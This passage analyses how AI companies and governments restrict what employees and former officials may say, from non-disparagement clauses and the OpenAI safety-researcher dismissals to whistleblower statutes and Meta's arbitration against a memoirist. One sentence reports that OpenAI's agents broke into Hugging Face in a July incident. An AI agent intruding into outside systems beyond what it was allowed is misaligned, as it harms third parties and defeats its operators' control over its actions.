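He also said that Anthropic would keep honouring its own side of mutual agreements. OpenAI had refused to release people whose non-disparagement provisions were mutual, but Anthropic released Nanda from his mutual clause when he asked. For people who had not asked, McCandlish promised only that Anthropic would not enforce the old clauses against anyone raising safety concerns about the company. That promise has the same weaknesses as Google's and covers only criticism about safety.

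Anthropic has since set written limits on its future non-disparagement clauses. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still allows non-disparagement clauses, but a clause may not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. The company also commits to an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures.

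The scope of the exception depends on what counts as a safety concern. A claim that Anthropic tests its models badly would surely qualify, but an objection like Liguori's to military contracts might not. Anthropic's board can also change the policy, although the company must publish any change. Employees are better protected if the exception is in their contract, because a later policy change cannot remove it.

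### The researchers who resigned in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading AI companies were "gaming with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI, so both companies' speech terms could have applied to him. Later that month David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety staff, quit and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic, as Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports.

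Under the companies' stated policies, neither of them should have been barred from this kind of criticism. Anthropic's policy protected public safety warnings, and OpenAI had promised in 2024 to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Only their contracts could confirm that the companies had followed those policies. Their criticism is poor evidence either way, since Liguori criticised Google while a contract forbade it.

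A critic who is free to speak may still withhold evidence, by choice or because of a confidentiality duty. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, resigned in June 2026 and the next month published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, which severely criticized the company's Pentagon deal. Turner chose not to quote private communications without permission and warned readers that they could not verify his descriptions of them. A critic whose contract forbids quoting such communications can still condemn the company, but the public must take much of the case on trust.

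### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI staff were openly criticising the company in September 2026. Mikita Balesni wrote on X that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. On 1 October, less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people, who turned out to be Balesni, Korbak and another researcher, Jasmine Wang.

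All three worked on AI safety. Balesni and Korbak had also helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, examine internal records of the attack. Korbak was the researchers' technical point of contact.

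OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The explanations they say they received were different for each of them, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report:

- Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.
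- Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or when, and put nothing in writing.
- Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers warned that their dismissals would make colleagues afraid to speak. The letter said Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

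OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

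Limited evidence suggests a pretext. Two of the three had worked closely on an investigation that embarrassed OpenAI, and they say the company never told them exactly what they did wrong. But OpenAI had tolerated their public criticism for weeks and said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter. Wang's case, by her own account, centered on her opening an executive's inbox. She explained how she still had access, but it is unclear from her explanation whether she had a good reason to use it.

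OpenAI has a reasonable argument for not publishing the details, which could expose company secrets or other employees, but that does not explain why it would withhold them from the people it dismissed. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three of them directly, which it could do without making anything public.

### Who decides what was secret

The two sides may not be arguing about the same accusation. OpenAI's phrase about mishandling information could mean that someone gave METR a secret, shared harmless material without the required approval, or looked at information they had no right to see. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Geo News referred to policies on both "accessing and handling" information, which fits all three readings.

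Balesni's defence that he removed sensitive details addresses only the first accusation. He decided for himself what was sensitive, and if OpenAI's procedures gave that decision to someone else, he could have broken them even if the document contained no secrets. Frank Snepp similarly lost his case because he skipped the CIA's review of his book, which the courts assumed contained no secrets.

Snepp had signed a written agreement, and judges decided whether he had broken it. In most American jobs, an employer can dismiss someone without first proving to an outsider that the person broke a rule. The company writes the confidentiality policy, investigates the suspected breach and decides whether the information was sensitive. A court or arbitrator may review the evidence, but only after the dismissal and only if the employee brings a claim.

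In a similar earlier case, OpenAI reportedly dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Without that detail, their colleagues could not tell which disclosures were prohibited.

This uncertainty is worst for people whose job is to talk to outsiders. Korbak's work required him to answer METR's questions about internal records, and almost anything useful he told them would ordinarily have been confidential. Employees in that position who don't know which answer led to his dismissal will probably say less, even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss him. Evaluators would then learn less about the company's models, even though no contract forbids criticism.

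Government agencies also decide what counts as secret in their own work, and the review of John Bolton's book shows that officials can abuse this power. But an intelligence agency has to give its authors a written answer, which they can rely on or appeal. An AI company could give its staff similar protection by approving in writing what they may share with an evaluator.

Anthropic's policy gives outside experts a limited say over what its risk reports keep secret. Experts who review a report see a version with few or no redactions, then state publicly whether they think the redactions in the published version were justified. They may not reveal confidential information, but Anthropic says it will not otherwise restrict what they publish, including criticism of its conduct during the review. They cannot overrule a redaction, and they have no role when the company accuses an employee of a leak.

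## Which company speech restrictions the law will enforce

A researcher who leaves an AI company may have signed an NDA on joining, accepted conditions on equity, and made further promises on leaving. A court might enforce only some of these terms, even within the same document, depending on contract law and a handful of statutes. Most of those statutes protect reports of lawbreaking much better than criticism.

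### Reading an agreement clause by clause

The researcher can take each sentence they want to publish, find the clauses that might cover it, and ask four questions.

1. Is the information secret? An NDA normally covers only information that is still confidential, so a former employee can usually repeat what newspapers have reported. If the information is a trade secret, the company can sue even without a contract. If it is merely confidential, like the minutes of a meeting, the company generally needs a valid promise.
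2. Is the statement only an opinion? A pure opinion reveals no secret and nobody can prove it false, so it normally breaches neither an NDA nor defamation law. It can still breach a non-disparagement clause. An opinion that hints at hidden facts, such as "anyone who saw the March test results would call them reckless", may breach the NDA as well.
3. What did the company give in exchange? A promise without consideration is usually not binding, however clearly the company worded it.
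4. Does a statute override the term? Some statutes void a clause entirely, while others only stop the company from using it against a particular kind of report.

Courts often delete an invalid term and enforce the rest of the contract. A researcher who gets a non-disparagement clause invalidated may therefore still be bound by an NDA in the same contract.

### Why the First Amendment does not void the contract

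The First Amendment limits only the government, so an AI company can ask for a promise of silence that Congress could not impose on the public by law.

One objection is that the company needs a court to enforce the promise, and courts are part of the government. The Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991). Two Minnesota newspapers had promised a political consultant anonymity but printed his name, and he lost his job. The Court accepted that a judge's order counts as government action, but held five to four that the First Amendment did not block his claim. It reasoned that the law on keeping promises applies to everyone and that the newspapers had chosen to make this one.

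Free speech can still matter indirectly. Courts may refuse to enforce a contract that seriously harms the public, such as a promise to conceal a crime, and in assessing that harm they may consider what the public would lose by not hearing the speaker. This defence is much less predictable than a constitutional right.

The analyst can invoke the First Amendment, but former officials have lost on that claim since *Snepp*, in which the majority also refused to apply the rules for private covenants. The researcher has no constitutional claim against the company but can rely on ordinary contract law.

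### Whether earned equity can pay for a new promise

Suppose the researcher owns 1,000 vested units outright. On their last day, the company offers to let them keep the units if they promise never to criticise it. Under the traditional rule, doing what one already has a duty to do is not consideration. The company already has to let the researcher keep the units, so the researcher could argue that the promise never bound them.

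A company can easily avoid a lack of consideration. Courts ask whether it gave something in exchange, but seldom whether it gave enough. A small payment is usually enough, as is a promise not to criticise the researcher or a waiver of the company's own claims. Anyone who plans to argue that consideration was lacking should first check the whole agreement for such a benefit. Neel Nanda, for instance, received cash from Anthropic for signing, so he could not have argued that he got nothing.

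The answer changes if the researcher agreed when hired to sign a release on leaving. The units were then conditional from the start, and the job and the grant of units were the consideration for accepting that condition. But the company can insist only on the kind of document the researcher agreed to sign. If the hiring papers included the exit form, with its non-disparagement clause, the researcher accepted that clause on joining. If they mentioned only a "general release", the company can demand a waiver of legal claims but probably cannot add a lifelong ban on criticism.

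OpenAI's condition, as Vox described it, was one of the vaguer ones. The company could have argued that departing employees know general releases often contain other promises. That argument is weak because courts tend to read forfeiture terms narrowly and resolve doubts against the drafter. A company that wants permanent silence in exchange for equity can easily write that into the grant.

OpenAI's later threat to exclude a former employee from share sales was easier to defend under contract law than its threat to cancel vested units. If the company had no duty to let him sell, access to a sale was a new benefit that it could offer in exchange for a promise. He could still have argued that the company's power over the sales was meant for running them, and that using it to silence critics was bad faith.

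### Pressure and short deadlines

A contract is voidable for economic duress if one side made an improper threat that left the other with no reasonable alternative to signing. Refusing to pay optional severance is ordinary bargaining, but threatening in bad faith to cancel equity the company already owes can be improper.

The employee will find it harder to show that there was no alternative. The company can reply that the employee could have refused to sign and sued for the units. That is a poor alternative for someone with most of their savings in the company, and a court might agree, but judges do not treat every expensive lawsuit as impossible. The employee also has to act reasonably quickly once the pressure ends. Someone who signs, sells the units and first complains five years later may have lost the right to cancel the agreement.

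A short deadline rarely invalidates an agreement by itself, but it can support a claim of duress, especially if the company refused a request for time to consult a lawyer. In California, an employer offering a severance agreement with a general release must advise the employee to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do so, according to *California's SB 331* by the law firm AALRR. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met that minimum, because seven days normally include exactly five business days. The stronger objection is that the company's own documents allowed 60 days. An employee who signed because a representative wrongly told them they had only seven could argue that the company had misled them.

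### Delaware's forfeiture rulings

The Delaware Supreme Court has made it easier for companies to take money back from people who leave. Many American companies are organised under Delaware law, and equity documents often name it as the governing law.

*Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, decided in January 2024, concerned a financial firm's partnership agreement that let the firm withhold deferred payments from former partners who competed with it. A lower court treated this term like a covenant not to compete, asked whether it was reasonable, and refused to enforce it. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, writing that Delaware judges hold freedom of contract in "high—some might say, reverential—regard" (quoted in a summary by the law firm Quinn Emanuel).

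The court relied on the employee choice doctrine. Under that doctrine, a forfeiture term leaves the person a choice because, unlike a covenant not to compete, it lets them take the new job and lose the money. The court also held that the term did not fix damages in advance, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Forfeiture-for-Competition Provision in Limited Partnership Agreement* (2024). Courts check whether agreed damages are a penalty out of proportion to the loss, but because of this holding, the term was not subject to that check either.

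*Cantor Fitzgerald* relied partly on a Delaware statute that gives special weight to partnership agreements, so its effect on ordinary employees was unclear. The next case involved Robert Rutledge, a former plant manager at the car-parts company LKQ, who had received restricted stock units and then left to work for a competitor. LKQ wanted him to repay what he had gained from the units. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the dispute, could not tell whether *Cantor Fitzgerald* applied to such units, so it asked the Delaware Supreme Court, which answered in December 2024 that it did. When the case returned, the Seventh Circuit wrote in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* that the forfeiture terms were therefore "not subject to judicial review for reasonableness".

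The ruling matters for vested equity because a demand to repay vested benefits gets no stricter review than the loss of unvested ones, according to the employment law firm Littler (2024). Epstein Becker Green's *Free to Forfeit* says Delaware courts may still refuse to enforce a forfeiture in cases of unconscionability, bad faith or other extraordinary circumstances. The doctrine also assumes that the employee left voluntarily, according to Morris James' *LKQ Corp. v. Rutledge* (2025). A company that had dismissed a critic would therefore have trouble arguing that the critic chose to give up the money.

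Neither ruling concerned speech, but a company could argue that the same logic applies to criticism, since a former employee can choose to criticise it and lose the equity. If a court agreed, the company might take $2 million over a single post without showing that the post caused it any loss.

Courts have good reasons to resist that extension. Someone who joins a competitor usually earns a salary that offsets the forfeited money, but a critic usually earns nothing by speaking, so the same loss is a much stronger deterrent. The public, which never agreed to the contract, also loses information. The justices in *Cantor Fitzgerald* weighed freedom of contract against competition, and they might decide differently if the contract suppressed warnings about a dangerous product.

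A Delaware court might well enforce a forfeiture for criticizing the company if the original grant plainly stated that condition and the employee later resigned. OpenAI's 2024 terms would have been harder to defend under these rulings, because the original condition mentioned only a release. The rulings require courts to enforce the bargain the parties made, so a company cannot use them to add promises later.

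Researchers who mainly live and work in California can also cite Section 925 of the state's Labor Code. It generally lets them reject a term that would deprive them of California's protections if their employer made it a condition of employment. The main exception is for employees whose own lawyer negotiated which law would govern the agreement.

### What each statute overrides

The laws in the table cover different people and different kinds of speech, and no single statute protects all former employees who speak about their employers.

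| Law | Whom it covers | What it overrides | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | Trade-secret liability for telling an official or lawyer in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and for sealed court filings | Liability for publishing the secret |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation | Use of a confidentiality agreement, or other pressure, to impede the contact | Secrecy towards the press and the public |
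| *McLaren Macomb* (2023) | Non-supervisory private-sector employees | Broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms in severance agreements | Narrow terms protecting trade secrets or barring malicious falsehoods |
| Speak Out Act (2022) | People in sexual harassment or assault disputes | NDAs and non-disparagement clauses agreed before the dispute | Clauses agreed afterwards; trade secret protection |
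| California Government Code 12964.5 | Employees in California | Terms that stop them disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace | Secrecy about the severance amount and about unrelated trade secrets |
| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who handle the most serious safety risks | Terms that block certain safety reports to officials or responsible colleagues | Bans on telling the public |
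| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former AI workers | If enacted, waivers of its protections | All existing terms, until Congress passes it |
| Section 43J, UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers and former workers | Any term, so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure | Bans on other criticism |

#### Trade secrets and reports to the SEC

The trade secret immunity dates from 2016. Employers are supposed to mention it in any agreement with an employee or contractor about confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can still sue that person over a leak, but cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from them under the federal statute. The immunity expressly covers claims under trade secret law, but not claims for breach of contract. A company might therefore try to sue under its NDA over a report that the immunity protects, though a court would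 have good reason to reject a claim that defeated the immunity's purpose.

Rule 21F-17 forbids any person to "take any action to impede" someone from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for some information about legal representation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. Because the rule applies to any "person", it can apply to companies that have never sold shares to the public. National Law Review reports that a federal court in New York rejected the argument that this exceeded the SEC's authority.

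The SEC also objects to terms that permit a report but remove the reward for it. Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 people who left the shoe retailer Foot Locker signed separation agreements that let them take part in government investigations but made them give up any whistleblower award, according to the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026). The company had removed the term before SEC staff contacted it, and the SEC did not need to show that the term had deterred anyone. Foot Locker paid $148,000, or about $1,000 per signer, without admitting or denying the findings.

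One of the 2024 allegations against OpenAI concerned the same kind of waiver. The Foot Locker order supports the whistleblowers' reading of the rule. But companies have settled every case the SEC has brought to protect whistleblowers, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). No court has therefore decided whether the wording in those contracts impedes reports.

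#### The labour board's rule on severance agreements

The 2023 decision in *McLaren Macomb* could help many researchers who want to criticise an employer, but it may not last. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces federal labour law, decided the case after a Michigan hospital offered severance agreements to staff it had permanently furloughed. The agreements barred statements that "could disparage or harm the image of the Employer" and let signers reveal the terms only to a spouse or professional adviser.

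The Board held that such terms interfered with employees' right to act together over wages, hours and working conditions. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), offering the agreement was unlawful even if no one signed it. The ruling protects employees without a union but excludes supervisors, and a senior researcher who directs a team may well count as a supervisor. It protects speech about working conditions, which would include complaints that managers punish safety staff for raising problems. An essay on whether AI threatens humanity has much less to do with working conditions.

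Jennifer Abruzzo, then the Board's general counsel, issued a memo in 2023 explaining which narrower terms employers could still use. Her successor withdrew it in February 2025. The withdrawal left *McLaren Macomb* in force because a general counsel's memo does not bind the Board. The Board applied the decision again in *Prime Communications* in April 2026, although two members were open to reconsidering it and said they lacked the three votes needed to overrule it. A month later, an administrative law judge relied on it to reject Detrex's terms, as Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) recounts. The company had forbidden departing staff to reveal "confidential and proprietary information" at any time, and had not defined what was confidential.

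The current general counsel, Crystal Carey, has since used a case called *Valley Radiology* to ask the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb*, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*. She wants the Board to prohibit only agreements that explicitly waive employees' labour rights in overly broad terms, according to Mondaq's *New NLRB General Counsel Signals Sweeping Changes To Biden-Era Labor Precedent*. Under that test, an employer could again offer the hospital's wording, because it doesn't mention those rights.

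Republicans now hold a majority on the Board, and it will probably grant her request. In September 2026, it reversed a different precedent, on employee misconduct. In mid-October, *NY Severance Rules Persist Despite McLaren Macomb Threat* (Berman, 2026) still described a change to the severance rule as speculation. A researcher leaving in December can cite *McLaren Macomb* in negotiations, but it would be risky to sign a broad clause expecting the Board to strike it down later, because the Board usually applies a new rule to pending cases.

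#### Harassment and other unlawful acts

The Speak Out Act (2022) bars U.S. courts from enforcing nondisclosure clauses against people who speak about sexual harassment or assault, if they agreed to the clauses before the dispute arose. A researcher who signs an NDA on joining a company and is later harassed can therefore speak about the harassment. If the researcher then agrees to secrecy in a settlement, the Act does not override that promise, though state law may.

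California protects more kinds of speech. A separation agreement there may not stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and a term that does so is unenforceable. If a non-disparagement clause restricts what someone may reveal about workplace conditions, the statute, as reproduced by Casemine, requires the employer to add a sentence preserving that person's right to discuss harassment, discrimination "or any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful".

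The law does not limit whom the employee may tell, so it is unusually useful to someone who wants to publish. The company may still protect trade secrets and confidential information "unrelated to unlawful acts in the workplace", according to guidance from the California Civil Rights Department (2022). It may also forbid a signer to criticize how its products look, because such criticism does not disclose anything unlawful.

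#### Laws about AI safety

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids frontier developers, the companies that train those models, to make or enforce a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from making certain safety reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a serious problem while working on advertising software would probably not qualify.

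A protected report must concern either a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. Protected reports include those made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and colleagues with power to investigate.

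SB 53's protection for people who have already left is less certain, because the definition refers to "an employee". A former safety researcher can argue that the company broke the law by making them sign the contract while they were employed, and so cannot benefit from it later. That reading is sensible, because letting the contract's speech restrictions take effect once the employee left would defeat much of the law's purpose.

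The federal bill would remove this doubt. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect current and former AI workers who report concerns to the federal government, including Congress. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office, presents the bill as a response to restrictive severance agreements and NDAs. Employers could not use a contract to waive its protections. The bill had six cosponsors from both parties but was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, so workers cannot yet rely on it.

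In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act helps only a worker who reasonably believes that the information is in the public interest and tends to show one of several failures, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety, as IBTimes UK explains. The danger need not be illegal, so the section is broader than several of the American laws. It can also cover a disclosure to the press in limited circumstances, for instance if the worker has already told the employer and it is reasonable to go further. A Google DeepMind researcher might therefore be able to publish evidence of a dangerous failure despite the lifelong ban on criticism.

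### Three statements by a former researcher

Suppose the researcher worked on safety testing for a frontier developer in California. They signed an NDA when they joined and a non-disparagement clause when they left, and now want to make three statements.

#### "The company's leaders are reckless"

If the researcher bases a statement on newspaper reports, only the non-disparagement clause covers it. Whether that clause is valid depends mainly on what the company gave the researcher in exchange.

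If the company paid optional severance for the promise, a court would probably enforce it. If it offered only units that the researcher already owned outright, the promise probably fails for lack of consideration. If the original grant made the units conditional on never criticising the company, the researcher accepted that condition along with the grant, and Delaware's forfeiture rulings would help the company.

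The statutes give this statement little protection. It reports no identifiable unlawful act, so California's law on separation agreements probably does not cover it, and it is not a report to the SEC. *McLaren Macomb* might protect it while that decision stands, if the researcher was not a supervisor and the criticism concerned working conditions. In Britain, section 43J would help little, because a bare insult contains no information that tends to show wrongdoing.

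Of the three statements, the one that reveals nothing therefore has the weakest statutory protection. Legislators wrote most of these laws to expose wrongdoing, and few legislators considered people who simply think their former employer is behaving badly.

#### A description of the unpublished training method

Trade secret law very probably lets the company stop the researcher from publishing this, so proving that the exit agreement lacked consideration would not help the researcher.

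None of the statutes in the table gives the researcher a general right to publish a trade secret. The federal immunity would let them describe the method in confidence to a government official, if they did so solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity would not cover posting the same description online.

The researcher can discuss the published information once the method is no longer secret, either because the company has published it or because a competitor has independently discovered it and described it publicly. They should still leave out unpublished details, such as the settings that make the method work well.

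The researcher can often make the criticism without describing the method. If the researcher writes, "The company cut training costs and then shortened its safety tests," readers can understand the concern and competitors learn almost nothing they could copy. That sentence might still reveal confidential information about the company's decisions, so the researcher would need to check it separately against the NDA.

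#### A report to a regulator about a hidden safety failure

Suppose a model helped testers design a biological weapon, and managers removed the result from a safety report that the law required the company to publish. The researcher's NDA covers this confidential, factual information, but several statutes can override the agreement, even if the company paid generously for the researcher's silence.

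SB 53 is the closest fit for a report to California's attorney general, because the researcher worked on safety testing and the failure involves a catastrophic risk. Their departure creates some doubt about whether the law still covers them, but the company made them sign the NDA while they were an employee, and a judge would have little reason to enforce it against such a report. If the report has to describe the training method to explain the failure, the trade secret immunity should cover that description, provided the researcher reports a suspected violation of law in confidence.

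Rule 21F-17 would protect a report to the SEC about the danger only if the failure also pointed to a possible securities violation, such as the company telling investors that the model had passed its tests.

The hardest case is a former employee from another department who finds a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53 may not cover that person, and the trade secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law. They would have to rely on a court's general power to refuse to enforce contracts that harm the public, without knowing beforehand whether the court would use it.

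The researcher from the testing team may be able to publish part of the story. SB 53 lets the state seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework or makes a statement that violates the Act, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Removing the test result could therefore be an unlawful act, and California's law on separation agreements protects disclosures to anyone about unlawful acts. The company would answer that the legislature had harassment and discrimination in mind, and that a false safety report is not an act "in the workplace". The statute's wording favors the researcher, because it covers any conduct that an employee has reason to believe is unlawful. But the company could still sue over any trade secrets in the published account, and the researcher would have to show that the same protection overrides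 the NDA they signed on joining.

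## What speaking in breach costs under each system

A former official who publishes without prepublication review usually has to hand over the earnings from the writing. A former employee who breaks a company's restrictions on speech can lose far more, including pay earned years before they wrote anything.

### What the government has collected since *Snepp*

Frank Snepp had received about $60,000 for his book when the government sued him for the proceeds. Later authors have lost millions. Matthew Bissonnette, a Navy SEAL on the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, published *No Easy Day* in 2012 under the name Mark Owen, without submitting it for review. In August 2016 he agreed to give up all the proceeds, which were $6.64 million according to Michigan Public (2016). He had also earned more than $100,000 from "leadership" speeches that nobody had cleared. Courthouse News' *Navy SEAL Settles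 With Feds on Bin Laden Book* also reports $180,000 from consulting, which brings the total to nearly $7 million. He had four years to pay most of it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Matt Bissonnette settles 'No Easy Day' case for $6.6M*.

Bissonnette said a lawyer had wrongly told him he did not need to submit the book for review. He still had to forfeit all the proceeds. He later put a second book, *No Hero*, through review.

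The government took more from Bissonnette than the royalty clause he had signed seemed to allow. The clause, as quoted by Courthouse News, covered payments "resulting from an unauthorized disclosure of classified information", but according to Good Morning America, the United States never formally accused him of disclosing any. It sued him for breach of contract and fiduciary duty, the theory that had worked against Snepp, so it could claim everything the book earned. Because he settled, no judge decided whether the clause should have limited the claim.

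Bissonnette's lawyer, Robert Luskin, complained that many officials had talked about the raid but only his client had been punished. This is partly because a constructive trust applies only to proceeds. An official who briefs a reporter anonymously and without payment may do more damage than a memoirist, but has no earnings for the government to seize.

The Edward Snowden case shows what happens when the author is out of reach. Snowden, a former CIA employee and NSA contractor, gave journalists a large number of classified documents in 2013 and has lived in Russia since. The Justice Department sued him on 17 September 2019, the day his memoir *Permanent Record* came out. It did not try to stop sales, and it named the publisher in the suit only to keep money from reaching him. Judge Liam O'Grady ruled that December that Snowden had broken his agreements with both agencies through the book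 and paid talks. The final judgment in autumn 2020 was for more than $5.2 million, with about $4.2 million from the book and $1 million from 56 speeches. The government can intercept money that passes through American companies, but it has little hope of collecting fees already paid to someone in Moscow.

### Sanctions that do not depend on earnings

A court can also order an author to submit future work for review, as one did with Snepp. His agreement already required this, but violating a court order is contempt, which a judge can punish with fines or jail.

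Agencies can revoke a clearance without going to court, and judges seldom question the decision. A retired analyst may not care, but one who now works for a defence contractor would lose the job, and two years of that salary could easily exceed what most memoirs earn.

Skipping review is not itself a crime, but disclosing national defence information can be, and each count under the Espionage Act carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors charged Snowden under that law in 2013 over the documents he leaked, years before he wrote a book. Bissonnette was criminally investigated but not charged.

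### How a company makes a breach expensive

A company that sues for damages has to prove that the speech caused a loss. Even if a customer cancels a contract the day after a critical essay appears, the company has to show that the essay was the reason. The employee's agreement can avoid this difficulty by providing for forfeiture of equity, which OpenAI threatened, or by setting a fixed sum for each breach. The company can claim that sum without measuring its loss, unless a court or arbitrator strikes it down as a penalty.

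Many employment contracts also require disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. The arbitrator can award money and order someone to stop speaking.

### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2011 and became its director of global public policy. The company fired her in August 2017. She says it did so while she was collecting evidence that her manager, Joel Kaplan, had sexually harassed her. Meta says it fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and its own investigation cleared Kaplan.

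Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026), filed against Meta this June, quotes the severance agreement she signed two weeks after her dismissal. She promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its staff, its products or her departure. Meta promised not to issue statements disparaging her. Any dispute would go to arbitration.

Meta's lawyers say Wynn-Williams accepted $780,000 (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). She says she had no reasonable alternative. She was still being treated for complications from a life-threatening childbirth, needed the health insurance, and wanted back more than $300,000 of her own money that she had spent on work expenses, including hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg. By her account, Meta then refused to repay almost all of it. She also lost 13,167 stock units when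 she was dismissed, worth about $8 million today. Unlike the equity that OpenAI's departing staff had already earned, those units had not vested.

#### The emergency order

In early March 2025, Macmillan announced that it would publish Wynn-Williams's memoir, *Careless People*, on 11 March. On 7 March, Meta filed for arbitration and asked for an emergency order against her and the publisher. The hearing took place without her on publication day. Wynn-Williams alleges that Meta sent notice only to a defunct email address from its personnel records, then sent the ruling to the address she used.

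The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ruled on 12 March. He had no authority over Macmillan, which had never signed the severance agreement, so the book stayed on sale. But he ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting it, to stop criticising Meta, and to retract her earlier criticism wherever she could. The order applied "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false". He wrote that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without emergency relief (Insurance Journal, 2025).

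Meta obtained an order silencing *Careless People*'s author five days after asking for one. The Justice Department had failed to get an order blocking John Bolton's book, even though a judge thought it probably contained classified information. Both books stayed on sale, but only Bolton could give interviews about his. The order did little to help Meta's reputation. *Careless People* sold 60,000 copies in its first week, according to PPC Land.

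#### What counts as promotion

Wynn-Williams asked Gowen to withdraw the order, and he refused on 31 March. Nine days later, she testified to a Senate subcommittee about Meta's dealings with China. The two sides then paused the arbitration to try mediation, which evidently failed.

She spoke in public about subjects such as digital warfare and artificial intelligence, and says she told organisers that she could not discuss Meta or the book. Meta sent people to watch, and in March 2026 it accused her of "flagrant violations", partly because other people at the events had mentioned the book or held up a copy. It asked for $1,500 for each violation of the order, plus legal fees and any income from the appearances.

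A second arbitrator, who is handling the full case, said in April that she had probably broken the order if she had appeared somewhere knowing that the book would be on sale there or that her presence would probably encourage sales. Her lawyers pointed out that airports sell the book. She says he declined to be more specific and left her to judge what was appropriate.

On 31 May she sat in silence on a panel at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales. The organisers had agreed not to sell her book. Meta still asked for further sanctions, arguing that her fellow panellists were critics of the company and that her silence had drawn attention to the book. It also wanted her to disclose future appearances in advance. Meta told TechRadar that it was "entitled to ask that the terms of that order be observed" (*She sat in silence as others discussed her "hostage situation"*).

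A ban on promoting a book is hard to apply to an author who has become well known because of the ban, since it makes news whether she cancels an appearance or turns up and says nothing. Meta reasonably argues that the Hay appearance was a protest and probably sold copies. But the severance agreement forbade critical comments, and she made none that day.

#### The money at stake and the present position

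The sanctions are small beside Meta's main claim of $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement. Twenty breaches would cost her $1 million. Meta also seeks compensatory and punitive damages and her earnings from book sales attributable to the breaches.

Wynn-Williams sued in a California federal court on 25 June 2026, asking it to set aside the order and the agreement. Meta replied that she was using the courts to sell books, according to Fortune (2026). On 4 September the judge ruled against her because she had waited too long. She had taken part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for more than a year before suing, according to *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026). The court apparently did not have to decide whether the order was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

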